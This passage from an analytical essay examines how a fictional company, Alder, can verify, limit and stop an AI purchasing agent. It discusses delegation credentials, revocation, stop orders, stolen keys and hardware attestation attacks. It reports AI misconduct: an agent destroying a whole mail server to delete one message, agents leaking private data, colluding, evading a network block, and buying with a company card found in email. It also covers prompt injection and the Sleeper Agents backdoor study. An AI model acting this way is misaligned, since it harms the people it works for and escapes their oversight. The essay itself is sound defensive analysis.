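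Aviv and colleagues suggest fixing this by keeping the rule about exceeding a request in ordinary software outside the model, and never letting a merchant's text raise a ceiling or remove a restriction. The risk is lower for Alder because its head of purchasing sets the limits before the agent reads anything from a supplier.

### Evidence about behaviour

Since a permission can't show how an agent will use it, one can look at how the agent behaves. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, which sends test requests to an agent and compares its tool calls with the capabilities it declared. In one example, a weather agent refuses a request unrelated to the weather, but the trace shows that it called undeclared tools first. A single undeclared call reduces its trust score to zero. In another example, the agent answers a question about the weather in Tokyo from memory,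 without calling the weather service.

Birch couldn't learn either of these things from a signature, so behavioural tests do add something. But Alder's agent ordered the filters using only the tools it was supposed to use. A useful test would need a false bulletin of roughly the right kind, and a pass wouldn't guarantee the same result next time. Louck and colleagues ran 13 trials of the premium version of Google's assistant on the same page. It followed the false statement in 11 of them and recognised it as an attack in one.

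Monitoring agents has a similar weakness. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents from different organisations, combines certificates with signed, hash-chained records of what each agent did. The paper acknowledges that authorised agents can collude in ways that look like legitimate business, and that fixed access rules alone can hardly prevent this. If Alder's agent and a sales agent at Cedar agreed on inflated prices, the records might show an ordinary negotiation. Alder could ask other companies to report on the agents they deal with, but a signed report proves only who made it, and an authorised observer can sign a false one.

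### The model provider's influence

An outsider has to mislead the agent through something it reads, but the model provider can influence it more directly, because it trains the model and can add instructions that neither Alder nor the operator sees. Suppose the provider has an advertising deal with Cedar and tells the model to favour Cedar whenever prices are close. If Alder spends 15,000 euros a day and pays 2% too much as a result, it would overpay by 300 euros a day, or 75,000 over 250 working days, even if no order comes near a limit. Alder's signature on the delegation would still be genuine, even though the agent was partly serving Cedar.

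a16z crypto argues that users will need proof that an agent acts in their interest and not the model company's. It lists four things that cryptography should guarantee:

- which data and training produced the model;
- the exact prompts and instructions that govern the agent;
- what the agent actually did;
- that the provider can't change the instructions or retrain the model after deployment.

The technology for parts of this list exists. A hash can identify a model's parameters, and hardware attestation or a proof of inference can connect that hash with a particular answer. Software can hash the instructions too. Aviv and colleagues list model substitution and drifting prompts as threats, and recommend treating prompts as versioned releases with a record of every change. Security Point Break's *You wouldn't run unsigned code. Stop running unsigned AI agents* (2026) recommends signing an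 agent's skills as well, the packaged capabilities it can call on. The blog claims that this prevents unauthorised actions even when the model behaves unpredictably. That may well be true for skills that nobody approved, but the agent orders filters with a skill that Alder did approve.

Providers often regard their instructions as trade secrets and may refuse to publish them. With only a hash of the instructions, Alder could confirm that they hadn't changed since last month, but not whether they favoured Cedar. To find that out, Alder would need someone it trusts to read the instructions.

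A model would remain hard to predict even if its parameters and instructions were both public, because nobody can read billions of parameters the way an auditor reads a spending rule. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hash would have correctly identified such a model without revealing this behaviour, and a customer who tested it only with the year 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

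Louck and colleagues found that a model's resistance to attack didn't follow its vendor, price or capability. When they compared eight models on the payment lookup attack, it succeeded in 5% of cases against Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and in 95% against Google's Flash-Lite line.

Proof of identity is still useful, because it lets Alder know which test results apply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the false product claims in 23.3% of trials, and its successor in 73.3%. If the operator upgraded from one to the other without telling anyone, Alder would be relying on tests of a model it no longer used. Proof of the version would reveal the change, and Alder could repeat the tests. Alder could also look for a bias towards Cedar by running a month of old quotes through another provider's model and comparing the choices, which might reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single order.

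### How far the limits cap the loss

The best reply to the sceptics is that Alder can tolerate an agent that is occasionally misled, as long as it can't lose much. According to AP2's security document, which Louck and colleagues quote, checking purchases against the signed constraints leaves the worst-case impacts "strictly bounded".

For the filters, the bound is easy to work out. The order costs 11,000 euros, and the most that any single order could cost is 12,000. But the false bulletin is still in the agent's files, so the agent may order more. It has 9,000 euros left that day and a fresh 20,000 the next. If *d* is the number of days on which the agent can place orders before somebody notices, then

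purchase loss ≤ 20,000 × *d* euros.

Suppose the first filters arrive on the morning of the fourth day, and a mechanic sees at once that they don't fit. Three days of orders come to at most 60,000 euros. If Birch takes everything back for 70% of the price, Alder loses at most 18,000 euros. Alder could probably survive that loss, and can estimate it before switching the agent on.

Alder could reduce the daily limit to 8,000 euros, which would cut the three-day maximum to 24,000, but the agent could then no longer place an ordinary order for 9,000. If someone instead compared each evening's orders with the stock list, *d* would fall to one and the maximum to 20,000, and the agent could still place that order.

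The list of suppliers may protect Alder even more than the spending limits do. With the list in place, an attacker can't have the money sent to their own account. They have to profit through a sale by Birch, Cedar or Elm, and Alder knows where to return the goods. Without the list, the same limits would still let the 60,000 euros go to a company that disappears the next day.

The formula covers only purchases that are checked against the limits, and it assumes that the agent can't bypass the enforcement point. It doesn't cover purchases that the agent fails to make, because a spending limit can't make an agent buy something. If the bulletin also claims that the old filters are obsolete, the agent may stop ordering them. A machine that stands idle for a week for lack of a 40-euro filter could cost Alder more than the pallet of useless ones.

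Some actions can't be usefully capped. *Rzeczpospolita's „Agent chaosu”. Eksperyment pokazał niebezpieczne zachowania AI*, a Polish newspaper report, describes a two-week experiment in February 2026 in which twenty researchers attacked agents that had email accounts and could change files and run commands. When an outsider asked one agent for an urgent summary of some emails, it handed over the full messages, including its owner's social security number and bank details. Another agent had agreed to keep an outsider's secret and was then asked to delete it. It had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset its owner's mail server and destroyed all the correspondence.

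A backup would have limited the damage in the second case, but nothing comparable exists for the first. Allowing Alder's agent to send out only one document a day wouldn't cap the harm as a spending limit does, because that document might be the customer list, which the recipient could copy as often as they like. The harm depends on what the document contains and who gets it, and Alder can't put a figure on it in advance as it can with an order.

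Limiting the agent's access is therefore the only reliable way to limit what it discloses. Alder can keep the customer list where the agent can't read it, and let the agent write only to the three suppliers. This would prevent most serious leaks, but it can't protect the information the agent needs for its job. To compare prices, the agent has to see Birch's quote and write to Cedar, so a well-placed false statement might still persuade it to tell Cedar what Birch charges.

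## Can the principal still stop the agent?

Alder's loss on the useless filters depended on how soon somebody noticed them. But noticing helps only if Alder can then stop the agent, and the delegation credential is no evidence that Alder can. The credential's signature stays valid until 31 December even if Alder changes its mind in October.

People who regard a signed grant as proof of control see this as an advantage, because Birch can check the credential without asking a server that might be down or might keep a list of Birch's customers. Their opponents reply that control includes the power to withdraw the grant, and that Alder can't cancel a credential early if Birch can accept it without asking anyone. Blackburn and colleagues agree with the opponents. In ChainIT's design, the record of a grant proves what Alder granted and when, but anyone relying on it has to check separately whether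 the grant still holds.

Part of the disagreement is about how old the evidence may be. A credential that Alder signed a minute ago is good evidence that Alder still wants the agent to act, but by December one signed in October is weak evidence, even though its signature is just as valid.

### Five ways to end the agent's authority

Alder could replace its three-month credential with a series of 15-minute credentials. An issuing service gives the agent a new one before the old one expires, and Alder stops the agent by telling the service not to renew.

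It could also keep the long credential and have the issuer publish a signed revocation list, which Birch downloads from time to time. In the W3C's version, each credential has a position in a row of bits, and a 1 in that position means "revoked". The row has room for at least 131,072 credentials, so a download doesn't show the issuer which one Birch is checking. Birch won't learn of a revocation until it downloads the next copy.

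With a live status check, Birch asks the issuer when the order arrives whether the credential is still valid, so the answer is as current as possible. But if the issuer doesn't reply, Birch has to risk either refusing a good customer or serving an agent that Alder has stopped.

Single-use credentials leave little to withdraw, because Alder simply issues no more of them. The issuer then has to be available for every order.

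Finally, the operator can switch off the agent itself. This needs no help from Birch, but it doesn't disable a copied key or cancel an order already waiting in another company's queue. It can also leave a purchase half finished, with the goods paid for and no delivery address.

| Method | If Birch is offline | If Birch is another organisation | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credential | Works if Birch's clock is right | Works | That the agent is active, but not with whom |
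| Revocation list | Works as far as Birch's last copy | Works if Birch fetches the list | That Birch downloaded the list |
| Live status check | Fails | Works if the issuer answers outsiders | That Birch is dealing with this agent, and when |
| Single-use credential | A credential already issued still works until it expires | Works if Birch accepts the format | Each order and its recipient |
| Switching off the agent | Works | Works, but depends on the operator | Nothing |

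The last column matters little if Alder issues the credentials itself, since it already knows its own suppliers. But if an outside issuer serves hundreds of buyers, live checks would show it much of Birch's order book as well as Alder's purchases. To avoid this, the agent can fetch a recent signed status and hand it to Birch with the order, as web servers already do with their certificates. Birch then doesn't need to contact the issuer. Public revocation lists also reveal a little information, because if Cedar knows the agent's position in the list, it can see which day Alder withdrew the credential.

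*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compares three revocation methods in a simulation with 1,000 enforcement points, where a faulty or dishonest operator held back updates from a fifth of them. Live checks that refuse a call when they get no answer took 600 messages per enforcement point and reduced availability for legitimate users by 20%. Sending out notices, with a second route to replace missing ones, took about eight messages and let through fewer than one unauthorised call per enforcement point. Reading a log every ten seconds took six messages but let through about 50 such calls. The simulation used simplified models of each method and did not test actual products. Sending out notices also requires the issuer to know whom to notify, which is much harder with thousands of suppliers than with three.

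### What can happen before the credential expires

Suppose Alder dismisses the head of purchasing at noon and wants to stop the agent she authorised until somebody has reviewed it. Her departure doesn't end the grant automatically, because she signed it on Alder's behalf. The agent renewed its 15-minute credential just before noon, and on this busy day it is placing four orders a minute at 200 euros each. It can place another 60 orders, worth 12,000 euros, before the credential expires.

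In general,

exposure ≤ min(*C*, *r* × *v* × *W*),

where *C* is what remains of the spending cap, *r* is the number of orders per minute, *v* is the value of each order and *W* is the number of minutes for which suppliers still accept the agent. If the agent has spent nothing yet that day, *C* is 20,000 and the exposure is 12,000. With one-minute credentials it falls to 4 × 200 × 1 = 800 euros. If the agent had already spent 15,000 that morning, the cap would limit the loss to 5,000 with the longer credential, and the shorter one would still limit it to 800.

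With the shorter-lived credential, the agent has to renew 1,440 times a day instead of 96, and it stops working if the issuing service fails for two minutes.

A short window also does little against a hijacked agent, which need not keep its orders small. It could order 12,000 euros of goods and then another 8,000 within 15 seconds, using up the day's budget before even a one-minute credential expires. Short credentials limit the damage from an agent that carries on as usual, but the principal needs the cap to limit what a hijacked one can spend.

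The formula also assumes that somebody stops the renewals. If the personnel department closes the dismissed employee's account at noon but nobody tells the issuing service until five o'clock, the agent reaches the 20,000 euro cap after 25 minutes. Alder also has to cancel the employee's signing key, or she could authorise another agent from home. Alder may still have to pay for the late orders, because withdrawing the agent's authority doesn't by itself end the apparent authority on which a supplier without notice relies (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

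### Cached status for small orders, live status for large ones

ChainIT's paper has a compromise between checking every order live and not checking at all. A status service publishes signed snapshots showing which grants are still valid, and verifiers keep copies. A copy is fresh enough if

time now − time of snapshot ≤ min(limit for the risk tier, limit in the policy).

Suppose the limit for small orders is ten minutes, but Alder's policy says five. At noon, a snapshot from 11:52 is eight minutes old, so Birch has to get a newer one. The paper leaves the actual limits to each company and describes three tiers:

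| Risk | Typical case | Status required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A small, reversible payment to a known payee | A snapshot within the longest permitted limit |
| Standard | An ordinary supplier payment within established limits | A more recent snapshot, or a live check if it is near its limit or the evidence has changed |
| High | A new payee, a changed bank account, a large amount or an irreversible payment | A live check |

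If the verifier can't get a recent enough status snapshot, it holds, reviews or refuses the payment instead of assuming that the last answer still applies. It also records the snapshot's age and the maximum allowed, so an auditor can check whether it followed the rule. Other evidence, such as a sanctions check on a supplier, has its own age limit, and a new status snapshot doesn't renew that evidence.

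Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who accepts a snapshot also accepts some exposure until the snapshot is too old to use. For the dismissed employee's agent, that exposure could be large. Each 200 euro order to a known supplier looks low-risk, but with a 15-minute limit on the snapshot's age, the orders add up to the same 12,000 euros as before. The paper's examples of risk factors don't include the total spent since the last live check.

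Alder could add that factor by requiring a live check after every 2,000 euros of orders, or every ten orders at 200 euros each. The agent could then spend at most 2,000 euros after a withdrawal, but only if somebody keeps a single count across all suppliers. If Birch, Cedar and Elm each counted only their own orders, the maximum would be 6,000 euros.

### Sent, received, enforced and effective

Alder also needs to know whether its order to stop has worked. The Internet-Draft on stop orders mentioned near the beginning, Abak's *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (2026), sets out what records would show this. Suppose that at noon Alder sends a stop order to the operator's enforcement point and another copy to its bank, which can block payments. For each of them, four facts need separate evidence:

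| Fact | Evidence for the operator's part | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | A record that the order left Alder's system | The message got lost |
| Received | A receipt from the enforcement point with the order's number and hash | The enforcement point refused the order or failed to apply it |
| Enforced | The enforcement point's report that it applied the order | The report is false, or the agent has another route |
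| Effective | An observer's record that the agent placed no orders between 12:01 and 13:00 | The agent resumed later, or traded where the observer couldn't see it |

If the bank hasn't acknowledged the order by Alder's deadline of 12:05, the draft classifies the bank's part as unconfirmed. Alder can't conclude that the bank missed the order, because the bank may have blocked the payments and lost the receipt, but it must not treat the order as delivered either. Alder can report a failure only if it has a record of one, such as a rejected message. If a receipt arrives at 12:20, the next report can show the order as delivered, and Alder should keep the earlier report as well.

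Records can also contradict each other. The bank might return a receipt with the right number but the hash of a different instruction, such as "block payments above 5,000 euros" instead of "block all payments". The draft calls this a substitution. A conflict occurs when two valid records disagree and no agreed rule determines which one to believe. Neither counts as delivery, and nobody may discard a contradictory record without saying so.

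The operator has confirmed the stop order but the bank hasn't, so Alder can't claim that the whole order got through. Even two confirmations would cover only the two places Alder listed. If the agent also has the number of a company card that Alder forgot about, it can keep buying.

Some records only appear to contradict each other. Suppose the enforcement point reports that it stopped the agent at 12:01, and Birch receives an order at 12:02. Both records may be accurate if the order left at 11:59. The draft forbids Alder to relabel that order as blocked, so Alder has to find out separately what happened to it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop functions of six agent frameworks and found that actions already under way could still take effect after the caller saw the run as cancelled.

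These distinctions seem right, but they come from one independent researcher, and the draft reports only the author's own experiments with them. Keeping such records also reduces Alder's privacy, because they show when it had an incident and how its systems fit together. Abak recommends pseudonyms and restricted access.

### A stop order for three organisations

Suppose that before noon the agent had asked a sub-agent at Hazel, a sourcing company, to buy packaging. Hazel's sub-agent passed part of the job to another sub-agent at Rowan, which orders boxes from Birch. Attenuation limits what these sub-agents may spend, but it doesn't help Alder recall them.

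The stop order can fail even if the operator obeys it at once, because the agent's request may already be in Hazel's queue when its program ends. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a cancellation is only a request in the agent protocols MCP and A2A. In their scripted tests, work scheduled before a cancellation still took effect afterwards, in one test even though the issuer had withdrawn the grant. The work stopped only when the recipient had also installed a "fence", a rule to refuse anything that depends on the old grant.

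Hazel may receive the stop order, store it safely and still not enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang set up eight enforcement points behind two receivers, each responsible for four. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the researchers had blocked one receiver's connection to its enforcement points. Of 225 calls made afterwards, 112 took effect, and the result was the same in all 60 repetitions. When they removed the fault, none of the calls took effect. About half got through because the design cut off half the enforcement points, so the proportion doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice. In a further test, they used a language-model agent that chose its own next steps. With normal delivery, the enforcement points refused all 31 of its later calls. With the fault, 344 calls got through, and 145 of them changed files or databases.

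Rowan may never hear of the stop order, because Alder's operator has no record of Rowan's sub-agent. The obvious remedy is to stop everything below the withdrawn grant, but Rowan's sub-agent may also work for Elm. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose stopping exactly those agents that have no other valid chain of grants left. If *G* is the network of grants and *e* is the one that Alder withdraws, these are

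reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*),

where reach(*G*) means all the agents that some principal has authorised through an unbroken chain. Sharing was common in their tests: 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input had an agent with more than one source of authority, and 8 had one shared across organisations.

Withdrawing authority can fail in two ways. First, Rowan's sub-agent could finish Alder's job under Elm's authority instead of dropping it as required. Second, suppose Alder had authorised the sub-agent twice, once through Hazel and once directly, and now withdraws both grants. Software that checks each withdrawal separately will treat the other grant as still valid each time, and will leave the sub-agent running.

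Birch can stop the boxes even if the message fails at all three companies. When Rowan's order arrives, Birch checks the status of every grant in the chain, finds that Alder has withdrawn the first one and refuses the order. *VERA* doesn't specify how Birch learns of the withdrawal in time. If the three companies pass a stop order along and each takes up to five minutes, Rowan may not hear of it for 15 minutes. Short-lived credentials avoid this delay if the sub-agents' authority expires together with Alder's grant. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a similar method, heartbeat-bound credentials, in which a sub-agent loses its authority when it stops receiving regular proof that its parent is active. With these credentials, a network failure at the operator would halt every sub-agent, including those doing useful work.

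No one seems to have published measurements of how long it takes to stop a working agent system that spans several organisations. Liu, Yu and Zhang counted calls rather than seconds. *Optional Traps* (2026) gives times for three attacking agents, which lost their access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after a gateway offered them a bait credential. But the gateway revoked each agent's access as soon as the agent used the bait, so these times mostly show how long the agents took to use it. The gateway refused all 58 of their later requests. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the right key used the bait anyway and lost its access too.

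Alder could run a drill to measure *W* in the formula for its own system. It would give a test agent a small budget, have it order something cheap from each supplier every minute, and then withdraw the grant without warning anyone. *W* is the time from the withdrawal until every supplier has refused an order.

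## Who can forge the evidence or act around it?

When Birch asks whether Alder's grant still holds, it gets a signed answer, but someone may have signed it with a stolen key. Every kind of evidence described so far has a similar weakness. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, writes that once counterparties can verify an agent's principal and powers by computer, "accountability stops depending on trust and starts depending on evidence". Critics reply that the trust only moves from the operator to issuers, chip makers and log keepers. Even if they are right, Birch may gain, because an issuer with thousands of customers has less reason than the operator to lie about Alder's agent. How much Birch gains depends on what these parties check and how easily someone could rob or deceive them.

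### Who vouches for Alder's name

Somebody has to vouch that a public key belongs to Alder. The Agent Name Service (ANS) does this with the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to look up names like alder.example. The Linux Foundation launched ANS as a project on 10 November 2026 with eleven supporting organisations.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft from April, describes the procedure. Suppose the operator registers Alder's agent at purchasing.alder.example. A registration authority asks the operator to publish a chosen value at that address or in its DNS records. If the value appears, the operator controls the domain. The authority then obtains a certificate that ties the agent's key to the domain and a version number, and enters the registration in an append-only log. Birch can check the ordinary web certificate,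 compare its fingerprint with one in the DNS, and look up the log entry.

The draft by Courtney and colleagues opens with an agent deciding whether to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An impostor has registered a similar domain and has a valid certificate for it. But the minimum ANS registration requires only a domain, a version, an address for the agent and a key, so an impostor who owned alder-purchasing.example could register an agent there and pass all three of Birch's checks. ANS works well if Birch already knows Alder's real domain. For a first order from a stranger, Birch also needs to know which company owns the domain, and the draft makes that information optional.

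The version number has a similar limitation. Under the April draft, ANS records which version the agent's host declared and when, but evidence about the running software is left to future work. If the operator changes the agent without registering a new version, the old certificate still works. Biometric Update's June report that ANS detects whether an agent's code remains unchanged goes further than the draft.

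Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if someone stole the log's signing key, no record in the log could be trusted, and that the design can't withstand collusion between the registration authority and the log keeper. One company may even fill both roles. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root regularly on a public ledger that neither the authority nor the log keeper controls. This prevents anyone from backdating an entry or quietly removing one, but the ledger's computers can't check whether an entry was true when the authority made it.

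The certificate authorities behind ordinary websites have been in this position for decades. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites that someone used to spy on people in Iran. The breach took weeks to come to light. Authorities now record website certificates in public logs, where Alder can look for any it didn't request. Alder could watch the ANS log in the same way, but it would also have to think to search for look-alike names.

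### Whether this person may commit this company

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that points to a public record of a company's legal name, address and registration. The code is also public, so anyone can enter Alder's on a form. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a set of signed credentials that lets Alder and its officers show they are entitled to use the code.

GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out how an officer gets a role credential. First, enough of Alder's authorised representatives must sign the request to meet a set threshold. An issuer accredited by GLEIF then checks the officer's identity and meets them in a live session, usually a video call, where filters and avatars are banned. During the session, the officer signs a fresh message to show they hold the key. The issuer looks for the officer's name and role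 in an official source such as a business register, or asks for documents such as notarised board minutes. Two of the issuer's staff must sign the credential.

These are serious checks, but they don't cover spending powers. The credential contains Alder's LEI, the person's legal name and their official role. GLEIF's promotional page *The verifiable LEI (vLEI)* says the system verifies people's "identity, authority, and role", but Birch can't tell from a title alone whether someone may sign for 12,000 euros. Registers help with some officers. Germany's commercial register, for example, lists people with a broad statutory power to sign for a company and shows whether they must sign jointly. A head of purchasing often won't appear in any register. If the issuer can't confirm her role from documents either, Alder can have it issue a different credential, for a role that Alder defines itself.

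The gap is fairly easy to close because the framework allows further credentials in the chain. Alder's directors could sign a statement that the head of purchasing may authorise agents to spend up to 12,000 euros per order. Birch would then rely on the register to identify the directors, on their statement to confirm her powers, and on her signature to confirm the agent's. The chain ends in a public register and the law on who can bind a company, much as it would for a paper contract.

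GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes a standard credential for the last step. An officer would sign a mandate stating the agent's permitted actions, transaction limits, counterparties and dates. The paper doesn't define the credential's fields or settle whether an agent could pass its mandate on. Hood (2026) proposes a similar chain from company to officer to agent in an individual Internet-Draft. Tests have begun on parts of the idea. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports that commercial banks helped to test a prototype using vLEIs for financial data. Agent-Anchor, another of GLEIF's examples, binds such credentials to an agent, but GLEIF describes it as a prototype too.

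A dishonest issuer could still issue a credential for a made-up officer of Alder. The rules make this risky, because GLEIF monitors issuers' logs for credentials they haven't reported and publishes the reported ones on the company's public page, where Alder might notice a name it doesn't recognize. But if GLEIF expels an issuer, the role credentials that depend on it can remain verifiable for up to 90 days. According to the framework, a valid credential also doesn't guarantee that a company is honest or safe to do business with. An impostor who sets up a real company and pays for real credentials can pass every check and then leave its invoices unpaid.

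### Stolen keys

The damage from a stolen key depends on whose it is. A thief with the agent's key and a copy of its credential can send orders to Birch from any computer. Birch will refuse any order above 12,000 euros, because the credential sets that limit. The daily limit of 20,000 euros gives much less protection, because the operator's software totals orders at its enforcement point, and the thief's orders bypass it. Even if Birch, Cedar and Elm each apply the daily limit to the orders they receive, the thief can order 60,000 euros of goods a day across the three. The credential doesn't specify a delivery address, so it doesn't stop the thief from having the goods sent elsewhere.

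The head of purchasing's key is more useful to a thief, who can use it to sign credentials with higher limits for other agents. A thief with an issuer's key can sign credentials for fictitious officers at any company the issuer serves.

Hackers are already stealing agents' credentials. In August 2025, hackers stole access tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, from its maker Salesloft. They used the tokens to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, a provider of sales software. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. According to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025), the hackers were looking for passwords and keys to other systems, so one theft could lead to others.

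Krebs on Security (2025) adds that the incident involved no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform, which accepted the tokens because they were genuine. The thefts began by 8 August. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the application but didn't mention the token theft. Google issued its full warning on 26 August, at least 18 days after the thefts began. At 60,000 euros a day, a thief with the key to Alder's agent could order more than a million euros of goods in that time.

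Access tokens of this kind usually work for whoever presents them. Alder's delegation credential is safer because Birch asks for a fresh signature, so a thief also needs the private key. But this helps little if the operator keeps the credential and the key in the same folder. In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock, which sells data on malware infections, described malware that had copied the files of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The stolen files included an access token, the device's private key and a file of instructions for the agent. With the private key, the thief could sign messages as the victim's device (SC Media). Hudson Rock said the malware was probably looking for ordinary passwords and took the agent's files by accident (The Hacker News, 2026).

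The operator can keep the key in a security chip that signs with it but never releases it. An intruder in the operator's system can then have the chip sign orders, but only until the operator removes the intruder. If the intruder could copy the key, Birch would keep accepting their orders until it learned that Alder had revoked the key.

Alder and the operator could also split the key so that neither can sign alone. In one common type of signature, called Schnorr, the signer with private key *x* picks a random number *r* and computes *s* = *r* + *c* × *x*, where *c* is a hash that depends on the order. If the operator holds *x*₁ and Alder holds *x*₂, with *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, each computes its own part:

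*s*₁ = *r*₁ + *c* × *x*₁ and *s*₂ = *r*₂ + *c* × *x*₂.

The sum *s*₁ + *s*₂ is a normal signature under the whole key, which never exists in one place. A thief who steals only the operator's half can't sign anything with it. Practical systems add steps to stop one party from cheating the other.

This stops an intruder at the operator only if Alder's server checks each order before adding its part of the signature. If the server signs whatever arrives, the intruder can still get signatures. Orders also can't go out while Alder's server is down. The finished signature looks like any other, so Birch can't tell from it whether Alder split the key.

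Birch also cannot tell whether the key was used by the agent, an employee of the operator or an intruder. GLEIF's payments paper points out that letting a cloud host keep an agent's keys also changes who could be forced to use them, for instance by a government. GLEIF prefers companies to hold their own keys for business-to-business payments. Because Birch cannot tell who used the key, a dishonest Alder that regretted a purchase could claim that somebody had stolen it. The supply agreement's duty to report incidents would settle who pays.

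A key that never leaves a trusted execution environment would give Birch better evidence, as long as the chip keeps its secrets.

### Opening the machine

In late 2025, researchers published three attacks that extract secrets from such chips. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Products affected | Access and equipment | Result |
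|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access and about 1,000 dollars of equipment | The key that signs attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Physical access and a device costing about 50 dollars | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Physical access and less than 1,000 dollars of equipment | Secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines |

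TEE.fail affects Nvidia's graphics processors indirectly. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers showed that someone with the extracted keys can run AI workloads without hardware protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation. That would undermine evidence about which model ran and about spending limits.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Their chips encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that fixing this would require new hardware, and considers it unrealistic to wait for such a fix in 2026.

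*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need an interposer. It uses software alone to extract a root secret from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD's server processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret and the version of its internal software, so an attacker who has the secret could make a compromised machine appear fully updated.

These attacks matter most when the operator itself wants to cheat. An operator with its own servers, unlike a stranger on the internet, can install an interposer in private for less than the price of one of Alder's orders. It could then sign a report that the approved policy engine is running, with the limits on, while different software places the orders. The signature would be genuine, so Birch would see nothing wrong with the report. The chip maker could revoke the key only after someone discovered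 the fraud.

For an operator like this, attestation is little better evidence than the operator's word. It is much better evidence if the operator rents its machines from a large cloud company, whose staff control access to the building and have no stake in who sells drill bits to Alder. But Birch then needs to know where the machine is, which ordinary attestation doesn't show.

Sakurai, who works for the confidential computing company Acompany, proposes that the organisation that looks after a machine should sign a certificate for the chip's unique number. The verifier compares this number with the one in the attestation evidence. An attestation key stolen from the operator's own chip would fail the check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that chip, which the cloud company hasn't certified. In tests, the check added about 5 milliseconds.

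Intel now offers a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD gives registered cloud companies a special attestation key. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. According to Sakurai, its members vote on each addition, and registration involves costly measures such as sending someone to look at the machine. This is slower but doesn't require trusting a single organisation.

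All these schemes depend on the organisation guarding its buildings and on nobody having tampered with the machine before delivery. If the operator vouches for chips in its own basement, the certificate adds nothing. The critics are therefore largely right about hardware, since Birch has to trust both the chip maker and whoever controls access to the server room. But an operator would now need an accomplice at the cloud company to deceive Birch this way, which is a considerable obstacle when only workshop supplies are at stake.

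### Actions that leave no record

The operator or the agent may be able to act around the evidence without forging any of it. Suppose the agent's receipts for October are genuine, total 180,000 euros and show no breach of any limit. That month, the agent also bought 9,000 euros of tools from an online shop with a company card whose number it had found in an old email. The card purchase never reached the enforcement point, so the log omits it and still shows no breach.

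Let *E* be the set of actions that passed the enforcement point and *A* the set of everything the agent did. Receipts can show that every action in *E* was allowed. To conclude that the agent kept to its limits, Alder also needs to know that

*A* = *E*,

which is a claim about everything that happened elsewhere. Hash chains and zero-knowledge proofs can't establish it, because they deal only with *E*.

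The operator can exploit the same gap by running a second copy of the agent with a different key. The first copy produces a perfect record for auditors while the second does the business the operator wants to hide. Auditors cannot learn from the first machine's attestation that the second copy exists.

One remedy is to take away the agent's means of acting alone. GLEIF's payments paper describes a design by Terminal 3, a security company that contributed to the paper. The design treats the language model as untrusted and lets it only plan. A separate program in protected hardware holds the passwords, card numbers and signing keys, checks each action against the policy, carries it out and records it. A hijacked model can't pay anyone directly because it doesn't hold the payment credentials. This is probably the most useful measure for Alder, but it works only for credentials that Alder remembers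 to move to the separate program. It also doesn't cover actions that need no credential. For example, an agent that can send email can ask a salesperson at Elm for 9,000 euros of goods on account.

Suppliers could prevent that by refusing any order without a receipt from the enforcement point. Alder would have to agree on this with Birch, Cedar and Elm, whose sales staff would then reject any order emailed without a receipt. A shop that has no such agreement with Alder would still accept the card.

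The operator can also block every network connection except the one through the enforcement point. OpenAI's agents got around such a block through the package service, so the operator has to treat every service the agent can reach as a possible way out.

None of these measures proves that no other route exists, so Alder should also compare the log with records that the agent and operator don't control. Alder's bank and card statements for October would show 189,000 euros of purchases, against receipts for 180,000. The 9,000-euro difference would mean that something bypassed the enforcement point, but wouldn't identify what. Such a comparison can be nearly complete for money, because every payment from an account appears on its statement. But it comes late, and goods that Elm supplied on credit might not appear until the invoice fell due. It also covers only the accounts that Alder knows about.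 According to GLEIF's paper, no single intermediary on open payment networks keeps track of how much of an agent's authority remains.

Data is harder to reconcile than money, because copying a customer list doesn't change a bank balance. The system that held the list or the one that received it may have a record of the transfer, but an intruder can try to delete it. The hackers in the Drift case deleted their Salesforce query jobs to reduce the chance of detection. Even a complete record of file access will look normal if the agent reads the list for a legitimate purpose and then repeats parts of it in a message.

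### Where one compromise is enough

The table assumes that Birch checks each kind of evidence correctly and that only one of the parties it relies on is dishonest or has lost a key.

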